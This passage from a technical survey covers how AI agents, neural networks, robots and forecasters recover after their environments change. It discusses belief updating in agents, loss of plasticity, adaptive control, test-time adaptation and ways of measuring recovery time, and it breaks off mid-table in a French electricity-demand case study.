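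Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, measured agents' beliefs directly. Their agents act in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, where an agent may see a knife on a table and still go looking for one. The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored a new observation. At three moments in each case, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact. They measured belief as the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", minus the same difference when the question was asked without any history.

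Before the action, the models favored neither possibility. After acting but before seeing the result, they held a strong, wrong belief about what the action had done. The result moved this belief in the right direction, but not enough to correct it. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the situation to the input, the belief became correct and success rates rose markedly, so the agents could often act on the fact once they believed it. Because the researchers chose cases where this failure occurred, the experiment helps explain the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

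The proposed remedy is estimate-verify-update. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expected its last action to do, whether the observation matches, and a revised summary of the situation, which it carries into the next step. This raised success rates in every comparison across three simulated environments. Two small Qwen models trained to use the procedure gained between 1.5 and 31.6 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2, the only large model in the comparison, was prompted to follow it and gained 0.7 to 8.0 points. When DeepSeek already wrote out its reasoning before each action, the gain was at most 3.1 points.

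The method may not work quite as its name suggests, because the paper's formulas include the new observation in the model's input before it writes its estimate. The estimate may therefore not be a real prediction, and the benefit could come partly from making the model restate what it has just seen.

### A new belief and the old action

In one AGNI task, the agent must use Git, a program that tracks versions of files, to restore a lost edit to a biography. In the changed environment, Git reuses an earlier decision, keeps the old text and marks the conflict as resolved. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 recognised that the old text was still there. It retrieved and saved the new text in one run, but in the other it accepted Git's resolved status and finished with the old biography in place.

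Singh and colleagues found other cases in which a correct diagnosis didn't lead to a new approach. GPT-5.5 went back to a failed approach immediately after a diagnosis 5% of the time, and Mistral-Large-3 did so 17% of the time. When the instructions stated the change but not how to handle it, the models regained, on average, 72% of the success they had lost on the largest task set. The remaining loss suggests that agents have some trouble acting in the changed environment even when they know about the change. An agent that knows of the change in advance can also plan around it from the start, so the 72% doesn't measure the effect of failing to notice alone.

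An agent's choices alone often can't show whether it failed to update its belief or failed to act on the new one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a choice between two options whose rewards reversed at trial 50. The model responded only weakly on average, and in some runs its choices didn't reverse at all. In those runs, it may have kept the old belief, or it may have formed the right one and still repeated its old choice.

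### Rules that an agent can test and discard

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's beliefs in a separate store of rules and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Each rule links an action, under certain conditions, to an effect the agent can check. The agent runs an experiment when the result could change its next decision, and it can use a rule in planning only after independent observations support it. Later counterexamples can narrow, suspend or retire the rule.

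In an adaptation experiment in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, an agent had to unlock a door with one of three keys. The blue key worked for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, but the agent wasn't told about the switch. The red key matched the door's colour but never worked. In the simplest version, the agent succeeded in 83% of episodes before the switch and 78% after it. A matched agent that couldn't use learned rules succeeded in about half of the episodes throughout.

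Two harder versions add steps that the language model doesn't predict. In both, the agent's success rate rose after the switch, from 62% to 95% in one and from 78% to 82% in the other, probably because the first 20 episodes include the time it took to learn the other rules. Without experiments, overall success in these versions fell from 79% to under 1%, because the agent never gathered enough independent evidence to rely on the rules it needed.

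In one run, the blue-key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the agent then set aside the evidence from before the switch. It succeeded again in episode 24, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed the rule for the green key. The agent waits for counterexamples in two separate episodes before it discards old evidence. This protects it from chance failures but delays recovery, a trade-off that also applies to change detectors. In MiniGrid, where actions have no random effects, one failure would in principle be enough.

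The key-switch test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, so it doesn't show how much a stronger model would gain from the rule store.

Practice on changed environments can improve adaptation too. Singh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary terminal tasks with reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on the original tasks, but only from 7% to 11% on changed tasks. When changed tasks made up half of the training set, success on new changed tasks reached 28–29%, with no loss on the original tasks. Success on new changed tasks rose to 38% when the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for diagnosis and checking affected how often the model diagnosed and checked, but added at most one percentage point to its success on changed tasks.

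## How quickly can beliefs stored in network weights be corrected?

Training on changed tasks improved Singh and colleagues' agent by altering its weights, which ordinary use doesn't do. To change them, a program has to run the network on new examples, measure its error and adjust the weights to reduce it. The speed of correction depends on the size of the adjustments, the data and, in deep networks, how much training the weights have already had.

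### The speed of gradient descent

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Its speed is easiest to calculate for least squares, where the forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is half the average squared error. Let e be the difference between the current weights and the best weights for the new data, and let C be the matrix of average products of the inputs. One step of size η gives

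e ← e − η · C · e

Multiplying an error along an eigenvector of C by C only rescales it by the eigenvalue λ, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each step multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.5, the speeds are as follows.

| Curvature λ | Error left after one step | Steps to halve the error | Steps to reduce it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
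| 0.1 | 95% | 14 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 138 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 99.95% | 1,386 | 4,600 |

A larger step size η speeds up correction in low-curvature directions, but the error grows without limit in any direction where ηλ exceeds 2. If the largest curvature is 1, raising η to 1.9 cuts the halving time at λ = 0.01 from 138 steps to 36. In the steepest direction, however, each step now overshoots and leaves an error 90% as large, with the opposite sign.

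A network with one weight and an input that is always 1 can learn the coin's bias. Its curvature is 1, and after each flip x (1 for heads, 0 for tails) its forecast p becomes p + η(x − p). This is the forgetting-factor learner with γ = 1 − η, so with η = 0.1 its average forecast comes within 0.05 of the new bias on the 22nd flip. If the network instead learns about a hundred coins, each with its own input, and trains on them equally often, the curvature for any one coin is 0.01. The same correction then takes about 2,300 examples, about 23 of which show that coin. Low curvature often means that few examples bear on the belief.

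### Networks that learn more slowly with age

In least squares, the curvatures depend only on the inputs, so the hundredth correction takes no longer than the first. In a deep network, they also depend on the weights, and earlier training can change them in ways that slow later corrections. Networks that have trained for a long time, especially on changing data, often learn new data more slowly. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, which is distinct from catastrophic forgetting.

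In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that networks can lose some of their ability to learn as they train on more tasks. They paired classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make thousands of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair at a time and tested it on new pictures of the same two classes before moving to the next pair. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a fall in test accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task, networks trained by standard methods did little better than a linear network, and some did worse.

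In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, with five classes added at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after about 40 classes and ended 5% less accurate. The third experiment most closely resembles a shift in a deployed system. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method learned well until the first change, then did worse after each one.

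The stability theorems for filters apply after every shift, no matter how many came before, but a network's recovery time can depend on how many shifts it has been through. A network can also get worse without any shift. When the floor's friction stayed constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models of 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (word fragments) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the main training, and measured how quickly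 the copy's error fell.

Training on other languages at first helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese, but all of them eventually began to learn it more slowly. The decline started right after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. A power law fitted these starting points fairly well:

number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline ≈ 0.000013 · (parameters)^0.83

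Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the number of training tokens before the decline starts by about 1.8. If the formula holds for larger models, the decline would start at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this agrees with 2025 work by Springer and others, who found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training, but found no consistent decline in seven-billion-parameter models trained for 2 trillion.

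The effect was much milder than in the ImageNet experiment, and differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese often hid it. Three of the models also slowed down when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so the abrupt switches weren't the only cause. The largest model tested had only 314 million parameters, so predictions for current commercial models would be long extrapolations.

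### Causes and remedies

Researchers still disagree about why plasticity declines. They initially attributed it to dormant units, whose output is nearly zero for every input, and to weights that grow too large. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured both, along with attention heads whose attention was spread too evenly or focused too narrowly. None of these measures tracked the decline in every model. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model, which declined more severely, showed no rise in dormant units after the fifth cycle.

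In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the various symptoms have a common cause in the curvature of the loss. In an ordinary network trained on a long series of ImageNet tasks, the curvatures ranged widely over positive values at the start of task 50, but almost all were near zero by the start of task 300. The table above shows why this would slow learning. In 100 steps at η = 0.5, a network removes over 99% of its error along a direction of curvature 0.1, but only 39% at 0.01 and 5% at 0.001. Prakash and colleagues make the same argument precise for a simplified network whose error is linear in its trainable weights. Such a network learns a task within its step budget only if enough of its initial error lies in directions that gradient descent can shrink in time.

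For full networks, they show that the collapse comes before the failure to learn, and that several existing remedies designed for different symptoms all prevent the collapse. These results fit their explanation, but something else could still be causing both the collapse and the slow learning. The language-model study didn't find a single cause, but it also didn't measure curvature, so its result doesn't count against their explanation.

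Some remedies act at every training step and others only occasionally. L2 regularisation, the most common of the first kind, pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step. Dohare and colleagues found that networks trained with it kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Their own method, continual backpropagation, did better still. It gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. They conclude that lasting plasticity needs a random component like this, but their result for L2 regularisation, which has none, suggests that it isn't always necessary.

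Prakash and colleagues combine an L2 penalty with a second penalty that keeps the network's internal features varied, and report that the combination matches or beats earlier methods. *SingularClip* (2026) also aims to prevent the collapse of curvature, while *FIRE* (2026) resets the weights in a way meant to restore plasticity without erasing too much of what the network has learned. The evidence on some remedies conflicts. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, worsened the loss of plasticity, but according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), other researchers have proposed one form of it as a remedy. The same paper finds that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually, and suggests blending old and new tasks to make an abrupt change more gradual.

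Remedies also have drawbacks. In the ant experiment, L2 regularisation made the weights so small that the agent couldn't settle into a good way of walking. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that pulling the weights more strongly towards zero helps language models learn new material later but leaves them with a higher error at the end of their main training.

### Adaptation prepared in advance

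A robot that suddenly carries a heavier load can't wait for thousands of training steps. Engineers therefore do most of the training beforehand and leave only a small part of the controller free to change.

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) freezes a trained policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, and adds a correction to each of its actions. The correction is a weighted sum of 2,500 fixed features of the robot's state. Only the weights change during use, in response to errors such as the gap between the intended and actual joint positions. One set of weights learns quickly and another slowly, and both gradually decay towards zero, much as a forgetting factor discounts old evidence.

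A gate then limits the correction in four ways:

1. It caps the size of the correction, both overall and for each joint.
2. It weakens any component that points against the frozen policy's own action.
3. It allows a larger correction when performance is poor and a smaller one as performance recovers.
4. It gives more weight to joints whose errors persist.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, whose mass rose by 15% in the middle of a run. They measured how many steps the robot's reward took to regain half of what it had lost. This took 168 steps with the full gate and 1,950 with the frozen policy alone. When they removed the second limit, which keeps the correction from opposing the direction of the original policy, recovery took 3,367 steps, longer than with no correction at all.

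Adding more features did little to speed recovery. In tests with increased friction, the correction without any gate never regained half the drop within 4,500 steps, even with 10,000 features. With 2,500 features, regaining half the drop took about 3,800 steps with a cap on the correction's size, 450 with a limit on its direction, and 189 with the full gate. Increasing the number of features to 10,000 raised the full gate's average time to 339 steps.

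The table compares other approaches on the heavier robot. OSI and RMA are policies trained on many variations of the robot. They adapt to each variation by inferring the robot's current physical properties from recent experience.

| Approach | Steps to regain half the drop | Final reward relative to before the shift | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 1,950 | 1.00 | 18,411 |
| Frozen policy with gated correction | 168 | 1.04 | 20,150 |
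| Same policy, still training | 3,813 | 0.56 | 14,432 |
| OSI | 3,556 | 0.99 | 22,289 |
| RMA | 4,500 or more | 0.97 | 21,923 |

The policy that kept training could change all its weights, and it ended with little more than half its former reward. OSI and RMA recovered slowly by this measure but earned the most total reward, probably because they already walked better. The frozen policy also returned to its old reward unaided, so the extra mass did little lasting harm. The improvement from 1,950 steps to 168 was therefore measured on a fairly mild disturbance.

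When the robot's motors lost 24% of their strength, the gated correction took 3,962 steps. Two classical adaptive controllers regained half the drop in 2,442 and 2,230 steps, although their final rewards were lower. The limit on direction also assumes the frozen policy still pushes roughly the right way after the shift. If somebody reversed the wiring of a motor, the right correction would oppose the policy, and the gate would weaken that correction.

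On a real robot arm with weakened motors, the average recovery time fell 19.5%, from 498 steps to 401. But the times varied a lot between the ten trials in each condition, and the difference in averages is only about as large as its standard error. In a single trial, a wheeled robot recovered in 86 steps instead of 1,000, but Jayasinghe and colleagues draw no quantitative conclusion from this result.

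### A bound on recovery after a switch

Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *BAPR*, try to guarantee how fast a reinforcement-learning agent recovers when its environment's dynamics change abruptly. The agent estimates the value of each action in each situation, which is the total future reward it can expect, discounted by a factor ρ for each step into the future. A Bellman update replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus ρ times the estimated value of what follows. This update is a contraction with factor ρ, so repeating it leads to the same values from any starting estimates.

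A switch changes the values the updates lead to. Let D be the largest change it makes to the result of one update of the old values, and let ε be the error that each update adds through noise and imperfect approximation. The error right after the switch is then at most E = (D + ε)/(1 − ρ). Once the agent has detected the switch, k further updates reduce it to

error ≤ ρ^k · E + ε / (1 − ρ)

The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the certainty required. The rest of the bound has the same form as the bound for a filter with a wrong model, the sum of a part that fades and a floor that remains. With ρ = 0.99, D = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the error starts at 101 and falls toward a floor of 1. The fading part halves every 69 updates and equals the floor after about 460. An agent that plans further ahead recovers more slowly, because its ρ is closer to 1.

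The bound requires the agent's belief about which dynamics apply to stay fixed during each update. Zhang and Zheng show what can go wrong otherwise with a world that has one situation, one action and two possible sets of dynamics, whose rewards differ by G. If the agent's probability for the better-paying dynamics rises by s for every unit of estimated value Q, an update becomes

Q ← (ρ + s · G) · Q + constant

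High value estimates make the agent believe in the better dynamics, and this belief raises the estimates further. If ρ + sG is 1 or more, the errors no longer shrink. With ρ = 0.99 and G = 1, an s of 0.02 makes them grow by 1% per update. In a simulated running task, a version of the agent whose caution depended on its value estimates scored 10% lower than the original but didn't diverge. Zhang and Zheng think this task stays below the threshold.

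The proofs were checked by computer, but they cover an idealised agent that calculates a separate update for each kind of dynamics. The agent in the experiments uses one set of networks for all of them and reduces its belief about the last switch to a single number, which sets how cautious it is. The proof of the detection delay also assumes that surprising observations point to a recent switch. The program's detector instead treats them as more typical of a long time since the last switch, and checks for a jump in its estimate of that time. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the detector used in the experiments.

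In one run with a simulated ant, the dynamics switched 22 times. The detector detected 13 of the switches, with a median delay of 13 training iterations, and failed to detect the other 9 within the 50 iterations allowed. Even so, over three runs, the agent with the detector averaged about 20% more reward than one without it. On the running task, the difference was within the variation between runs, and in two tasks that require balance, neither agent learned to move well.

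Zhang and Zheng attribute the poor results in the balance tasks partly to the replay buffer, which stores the past experience these agents train on. After a switch, the buffer still contains data from the old dynamics alongside the new. Gradient descent on this mixture converges to weights that fit the old and new data together, as the fixed-coin learner's average does. Extra training steps can't correct this until the old data leave the buffer.

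### Adapting without labels

The robots above could measure their own tracking errors or rewards. An image classifier in use usually gets no such feedback, because nobody provides the correct labels. Test-time adaptation updates its weights anyway, using only the new inputs and the classifier's own predictions. Tent, a well-known method from 2021, makes the predictions more confident by reducing their entropy.

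With two classes, gradient descent on the entropy changes the log-odds z of a single prediction by

z ← z + η · z · p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that corresponds to z. The true label doesn't appear in this formula, so the update strengthens whatever the classifier already believes. If a shift leads it to give the wrong class a probability of 62%, ten updates with η = 1 raise this to 92%.

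Entropy minimization can still help because many inputs share the same weights, so confident predictions can correct uncertain ones. Suppose a classifier normally gives log-odds of +2 for one class and −2 for the other, and the two classes are equally common. A change in lighting then adds an offset s to every input's log-odds, and adaptation can change only this offset. If s is small, it halves in about 12 steps with a learning rate of η = 1.

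When the offset s is larger than about 1.6, the same update increases it. At s = 1.7, the two classes have log-odds of 3.7 and −0.3, so the classifier still labels every input correctly, but after 19 steps of adaptation it puts them all in the same class. If the classifier were less confident, with normal log-odds of +1 and −1 (a probability of 73% for the right class), even the smallest offset would grow.

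In this example, entropy falls during both the recovery and the collapse, so someone monitoring only the classifier's confidence couldn't tell them apart. A few labelled examples would reveal the difference. Without labels, the safest course is to limit how far the weights can move from their original values, as Jayasinghe and colleagues' cap does for the robot's correction, although this also limits how large a shift the adaptation can correct.

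### Outdated facts in language models

A language model's weights store information from its training data, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. If a country elects a new president the next day, the model is still more likely to name the old one. According to Dohare and colleagues, developers usually freeze the weights before release. Further training on new data tends to have too large or too small an effect, so developers who want to add a substantial amount of data often train a new network on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars.

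Recovery time then depends on the release schedule. If a developer moves the cutoff forward every 6 months and releases each model 4 months after its cutoff, the newest available model will be wrong about a fact that changes at a random moment for an average of 7 months, 3 until the next cutoff and 4 until the release. Even the new model may be trained mostly on out-of-date text. For example, if a football club replaces its manager of ten years six months before the cutoff, and the press has written about the club at a steady rate, only about one article in twenty names the new manager. A model that ignored the articles' dates would keep the old belief, as the fixed-coin learner does.

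Editing changes a fact directly in the weights. In a single linear layer with weights W, the smallest change that makes an input k produce a new output v is

W ← W + (v − W · k) · kᵀ / (k · k)

This is one step of gradient descent, with the step size chosen to fully correct the answer for k. It also changes the output for any other input k′ by (k · k′)/(k · k) times the correction. If this factor is 0.3 for a differently worded question about the manager, the answer to that question receives only 30% of the correction. If the factor is also 0.3 for a question about another club, that answer changes by the same amount even though it didn't need correcting.

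A statement in the context can override an outdated fact without changing the weights, but the weights still supply the starting belief. Suppose the weights favour the old manager over the new one by 99 to 1, and the model treats a sentence in its prompt as 50 times likelier if the new manager has taken over. The odds are then still about 2 to 1 for the old manager, and it would take a second, independent source to reverse them. Gupta and colleagues found such resistance in models without instruction tuning. Some resistance is useful because prompts can contain false claims, and a model that always accepted them would give up correct beliefs. A correction in the context lasts for only one conversation.

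## How is recovery speed measured in deployed systems?

People who run deployed systems often don't know when a change happened or what the right answer was afterwards. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew both because they caused the change themselves. Even with a complete record of a system's errors, the people running it have to choose how to calculate a recovery time from it.

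### One record, several recovery times

Suppose two systems, X and Y, forecast a shop's daily sales, and both are off by 2% on a normal day. Then a rival shop opens next door. The table gives made-up percentage errors for the next ten days.

| Days since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of X (%) | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
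| Error of Y (%) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This curve of error against steps since the change is the most complete measure, and the others reduce it to a single number. Here, the system counts as recovered when its error is within one percentage point of the old 2%.

| Measure | X | Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until the error first comes within the tolerance | 5 | 6 | X |
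| Days until it comes within the tolerance and stays there | 8 | 6 | Y |
| Days to half recovery (an error of 6% or less) | 3 | 5 | X |
| Accumulated excess error over ten days (percentage points) | 25 | 33 | X |
| Accuracy on day 3 (Recovery@3) | 95% | 91% | X |
| Accuracy on day 7 (Recovery@7) | 96% | 98% | Y |

X improves quickly but takes a while to settle, whereas Y hardly improves for four days and then recovers almost at once. The first two rows differ only in whether the error has to stay within the tolerance, and this reverses which system counts as faster. Half recovery, which Jayasinghe and colleagues used for their robots, doesn't measure anything after the halfway point. A system whose error got stuck at 5% would still count as half recovered, even though its accumulated excess error would grow by 3 points every day.

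The best measure of recovery speed depends on the consequences of the errors. If a shop throws away food in proportion to the forecast error, accumulated excess error matters most, so X is better. If the manager orders by hand until the forecasts are reliable again, the time until the error stays within the tolerance matters more, so Y is better.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, combine several measures into one score. They rescale performance to run from 0 to 1 and follow it for a fixed window after the shift:

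score = √(m · z) / [1 + (recovery time / window length) · (1 − g) · (1 − z)]

Here z is performance at the end of the window, g is the improvement since the lowest point, and m is the average over the window, adjusted towards the average before the shift. If performance falls to 0.3 and ends at 0.9, the denominator is at most 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.04, so the recovery time itself can lower the score by only about 4%. Slow recovery also lowers m, but two systems with similar average and final performance will get similar scores even if one took far longer to recover.

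Smoothing the curve can also distort a recovery time. In a grid-world experiment, Wibowo and colleagues plot success rates as moving averages over the last 50 episodes. Suppose a system that always succeeded fails in the first ten episodes after a shift and then always succeeds again. Its 50-episode average doesn't return to 0.95 until the 58th episode after the shift. The average also falls by only 0.02 after the first failure, which makes the immediate damage look small.

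The ranking of methods in that experiment depended on what had changed. When obstacles began to move, DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, returned close to its old success rate, but the same change harmed PPO, another standard method, more than the other four changes tested.

### When long-run accuracy gives the wrong ranking

Developers often choose between systems by their average accuracy over a long test, which gives little weight to the few steps after a shift. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether this picks the systems that recover best. It compares methods for managing a language-model agent's memory on two benchmarks, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Long. It ranks the methods by both long-run accuracy and Recovery@T, then compares the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

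For simple word-matching methods on LoCoMo, the correlation was −0.30 when the task included an interruption. The inversion rate, presumably the share of pairs of methods that changed order, was 0.60. On HaluMem-Long, the correlation was 0.02 and the inversion rate 0.50, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Zhang also reports that agreement fell by 0.24, from 0.94 to 0.70 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.12 to 0.37). This is evidence that agreement fell, but not that the rankings reversed, because rankings with a correlation of 0.70 still largely match. The study is a workshop paper, so its results are preliminary.

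An agent can also recover quickly because the new task is easy, so recovery time alone can't show how well it adapted. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?*, another workshop paper, moved agents from programming tasks to mathematics in 60 runs of 979 episodes each. Memory had raised accuracy on the programming tasks from 39% to between 54% and 61%. After the move, recovery depended mostly on how good the underlying model already was at the new subject. When the new subject was easier, agents with and without memory converged quickly.

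### A baseline for full recovery

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, proposed what appears to be the first systematic protocol for this problem. They point out that real data streams rarely come with the date of a change, or with any indication of how well a learner could do after it. Their solution is to build the change from real data and run the same learner on three streams:

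1. Stream A follows the old rule throughout.
2. Stream B follows the new rule throughout.
3. Stream C starts as A and gradually turns into B. At time t, each example comes from A with probability 1/(1 + e^(4(t − t₀)/w)), where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and w sets its length.

For example, A could contain quality ratings of red wines and B those of white wines. The learner's accuracy on B shows how well it can do when it has never seen the old rule, so full recovery on C means reaching that level. The recovery phase starts when accuracy on C falls below 95% of accuracy on A and ends when it reaches 95% of accuracy on B. The protocol also records the largest loss of accuracy on C, relative to the lower of the A and B accuracy curves.

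Each example first tests the learner and then trains it. Separate test blocks would interrupt training, so the learner would stop adapting during each block and seem slower than it is. Shaker and Hüllermeier also recommend averaging over many random orderings of the data. Averages hide the shape of individual recoveries, though. If a learner recovers abruptly but at a different time in each run, the average curve rises smoothly.

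One measure of recovery speed is the length of the recovery phase divided by the length of the whole stream. A phase of 500 examples counts as 0.05 in a stream of 10,000 and 0.005 in a stream of 100,000, so figures from streams of different lengths aren't comparable.

In one case study, a learner that stores examples and deletes outdated ones recovered on every stream. Learners that build decision trees recovered well on long artificial streams but often failed on short real ones. On a set of 683 breast-cancer cases, where the new rule swapped the labels "benign" and "malignant", neither tree learner recovered before the data ran out. The researchers suspect that the stream was too short to rebuild a tree.

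A deployed system receives only stream C. The closest approximation to stream B comes from training a fresh copy of the system on data from after the change, once there is enough of it, and using that copy's accuracy as the target.

### Systems that never recover

Engineers often report the mean time to recovery, the average time between detecting a failure and fixing it. If the average leaves out unfixed failures, it can be short even when recovery is rare.

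*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) describes an agent that had 30 steps to gather evidence for a question. From step 5 on, a fault sent its search tool a query meant for a different question. A monitor compared the evidence the agent expected with the evidence it found, and started a recovery procedure when the mismatch got too large. The monitor detected the fault in 79.2% of 120 episodes, on average 7.81 steps after the fault began.

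The mean recovery time was 4.00 steps, but only about 3 of the 95 detected cases (3%) recovered, and the mean excludes the other 92. The paper gives the spread as 0.82 steps in one place and 1.41 in another, but three cases are too few to estimate it reliably. Recovery time was also measured from detection, so a typical successful recovery came roughly 12 steps after the fault.

The same bias distorts comparisons between versions of the system. Or removed parts of the recovery procedure one at a time.

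| Version | Cases detected | Detected cases that recovered | Mean recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 79% | 3% | 4.00 |
| Without rollback to an earlier state | 100% | 11% | 9.62 |
| Without control over how strongly new evidence counts | 100% | 19% | 4.00 |
| Without a backup for the search tool | 78% | 0% | – |

Removing rollback more than doubles the mean recovery time. However, about 13 of the 120 episodes recover without rollback, compared with 3 under the full procedure. The higher mean comes partly from episodes that the full procedure never resolved.

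By this measure, an agent has recovered when its expectations match the evidence again, even if its belief is wrong. An agent without the recovery procedure drifted towards the wrong question as it kept adapting to the misdirected search results, but it still looked stable because the mismatch shrank.

A simple correction, used by Wibowo and colleagues, is to count every unrecovered case as lasting the whole observation period. The agent had about 17 steps left on average after detection, so counting each of the 92 unrecovered cases as 17 steps raises the mean from 4.0 to 16.6. This mean is still too low, because the true recovery times are longer than 17 steps or infinite.

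Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, treats unrecovered cases as censored: the recovery time is at least as long as the observation period, but its exact value is unknown. Suppose an operator follows ten shifts. Two systems recover on day 3. On day 4, the world changes again for four of the others, so the operator can't follow those recoveries any further. Two more systems recover on day 6, and the last two still haven't recovered when the study ends on day 10. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share still unrecovered by multiplying the proportions that remain after each recovery:

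Share unrecovered after day 3: 8/10 = 0.8

Share unrecovered after day 6: 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.4

The second fraction has a denominator of 4 because the operator was following only four systems by then. The estimated chance of recovery within six days is therefore 60%. Counting the four interrupted cases as failures would lower it to 40%. Averaging only the successes would give a recovery time of 4.5 days, without showing that any system had failed.

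The method assumes that interrupted cases would have recovered at the same rate as the rest. If operators restart a system whenever it is doing badly, the hardest cases drop out early and the estimate is too optimistic. For Or's agent, the curve would level off with about 97% unrecovered, so there would be no median recovery time.

### Why the field is harder than the laboratory

Recovery time is measured from the date of the change. When that date is unknown, Wibowo and colleagues suggest comparing average performance before and after each candidate date and looking for a drop of at least a set size. They warn that such a drop doesn't prove that the world changed. The method also misses changes that a system handled without a large drop in performance, so the sample overrepresents bad recoveries.

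Measuring recovery from a late alarm makes it look faster than it was. The coin filter with q = 0.01 takes 11 flips after the shift to bring its forecast within 0.05 of the new value. If measurement starts when a detector raises an alarm 9 flips after the shift, the measured recovery time is only 2 flips.

Correct answers may also arrive late, which delays both recovery and its measurement. A bank that makes one-year loans has to wait up to a year to learn whether a borrower repays. If the learner with a forgetting factor of 0.9 sees each coin flip 30 flips late, its average estimate comes within 0.05 of the new bias after 52 flips instead of 22. Anyone measuring the recovery has to wait for the same results and then assign each error to the date of the forecast. Sorting errors by the date the answer arrived would make the recovery appear 30 flips later than it was.

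The first outcomes to arrive can be misleading. A borrower with a one-year loan can default at any time, but the bank counts the loan as repaid only at the end of the year. After three months, nearly all the known outcomes of new loans are defaults, so even a perfectly accurate forecast will look far too optimistic.

A second shift may come before the system has recovered from the first. Wibowo and colleagues require that the windows before and after a shift contain no other shift. This avoids mixing the effects of different shifts, but it excludes periods of rapid change, when recovery may be hardest.

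The correct belief is usually unobservable. An observer needs 75 flips to estimate the coin's new bias with a standard error of 0.05, so a filter can recover long before anyone has enough data to confirm it. Recovery is easier to measure across many parallel cases. If a hundred coins change in the same way at the same moment, one flip of each gives a standard error of 0.043, so an observer can follow the average recovery flip by flip.

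### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

Forecasting electricity demand is a good test of recovery speed because the true values arrive quickly and the date of a large shift is known. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, demand fell sharply and weekdays began to look like Saturdays. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested how well various forecasting methods adapted to the change.

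EDF's main forecasting tool was a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up separate curves for factors such as temperature and time of year. The version in the study also used demand from the previous day and week, and had a separate model for each half-hour of the day, trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019. Such models usually have an error of around 1%, but in the first weeks of lockdown the error rose to about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

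The adaptive versions keep the shape of each curve and use a Kalman filter to adjust a multiplier for it, which leaves only about ten numbers to relearn. A static filter treats the multipliers as constant, while a dynamic one lets them drift at rates that best fit the training data. The researchers also tried both filters with a break, which greatly increases the filter's uncertainty at the start of the lockdown so that the next readings have a strong effect on its estimates.

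The table gives the mean absolute percentage error from September 2019 to 15 March 2020, from 16 March to 15 April, and from 16 April to 7 June. The last column is the accumulated excess error over the 84 days from 16 March, calculated from these averages. Methods that differ from a simpler model only after the lockdown began have the same error as that model before it.

| Method | Before | First month | Next 53 days | Excess error (percentage points × days) |
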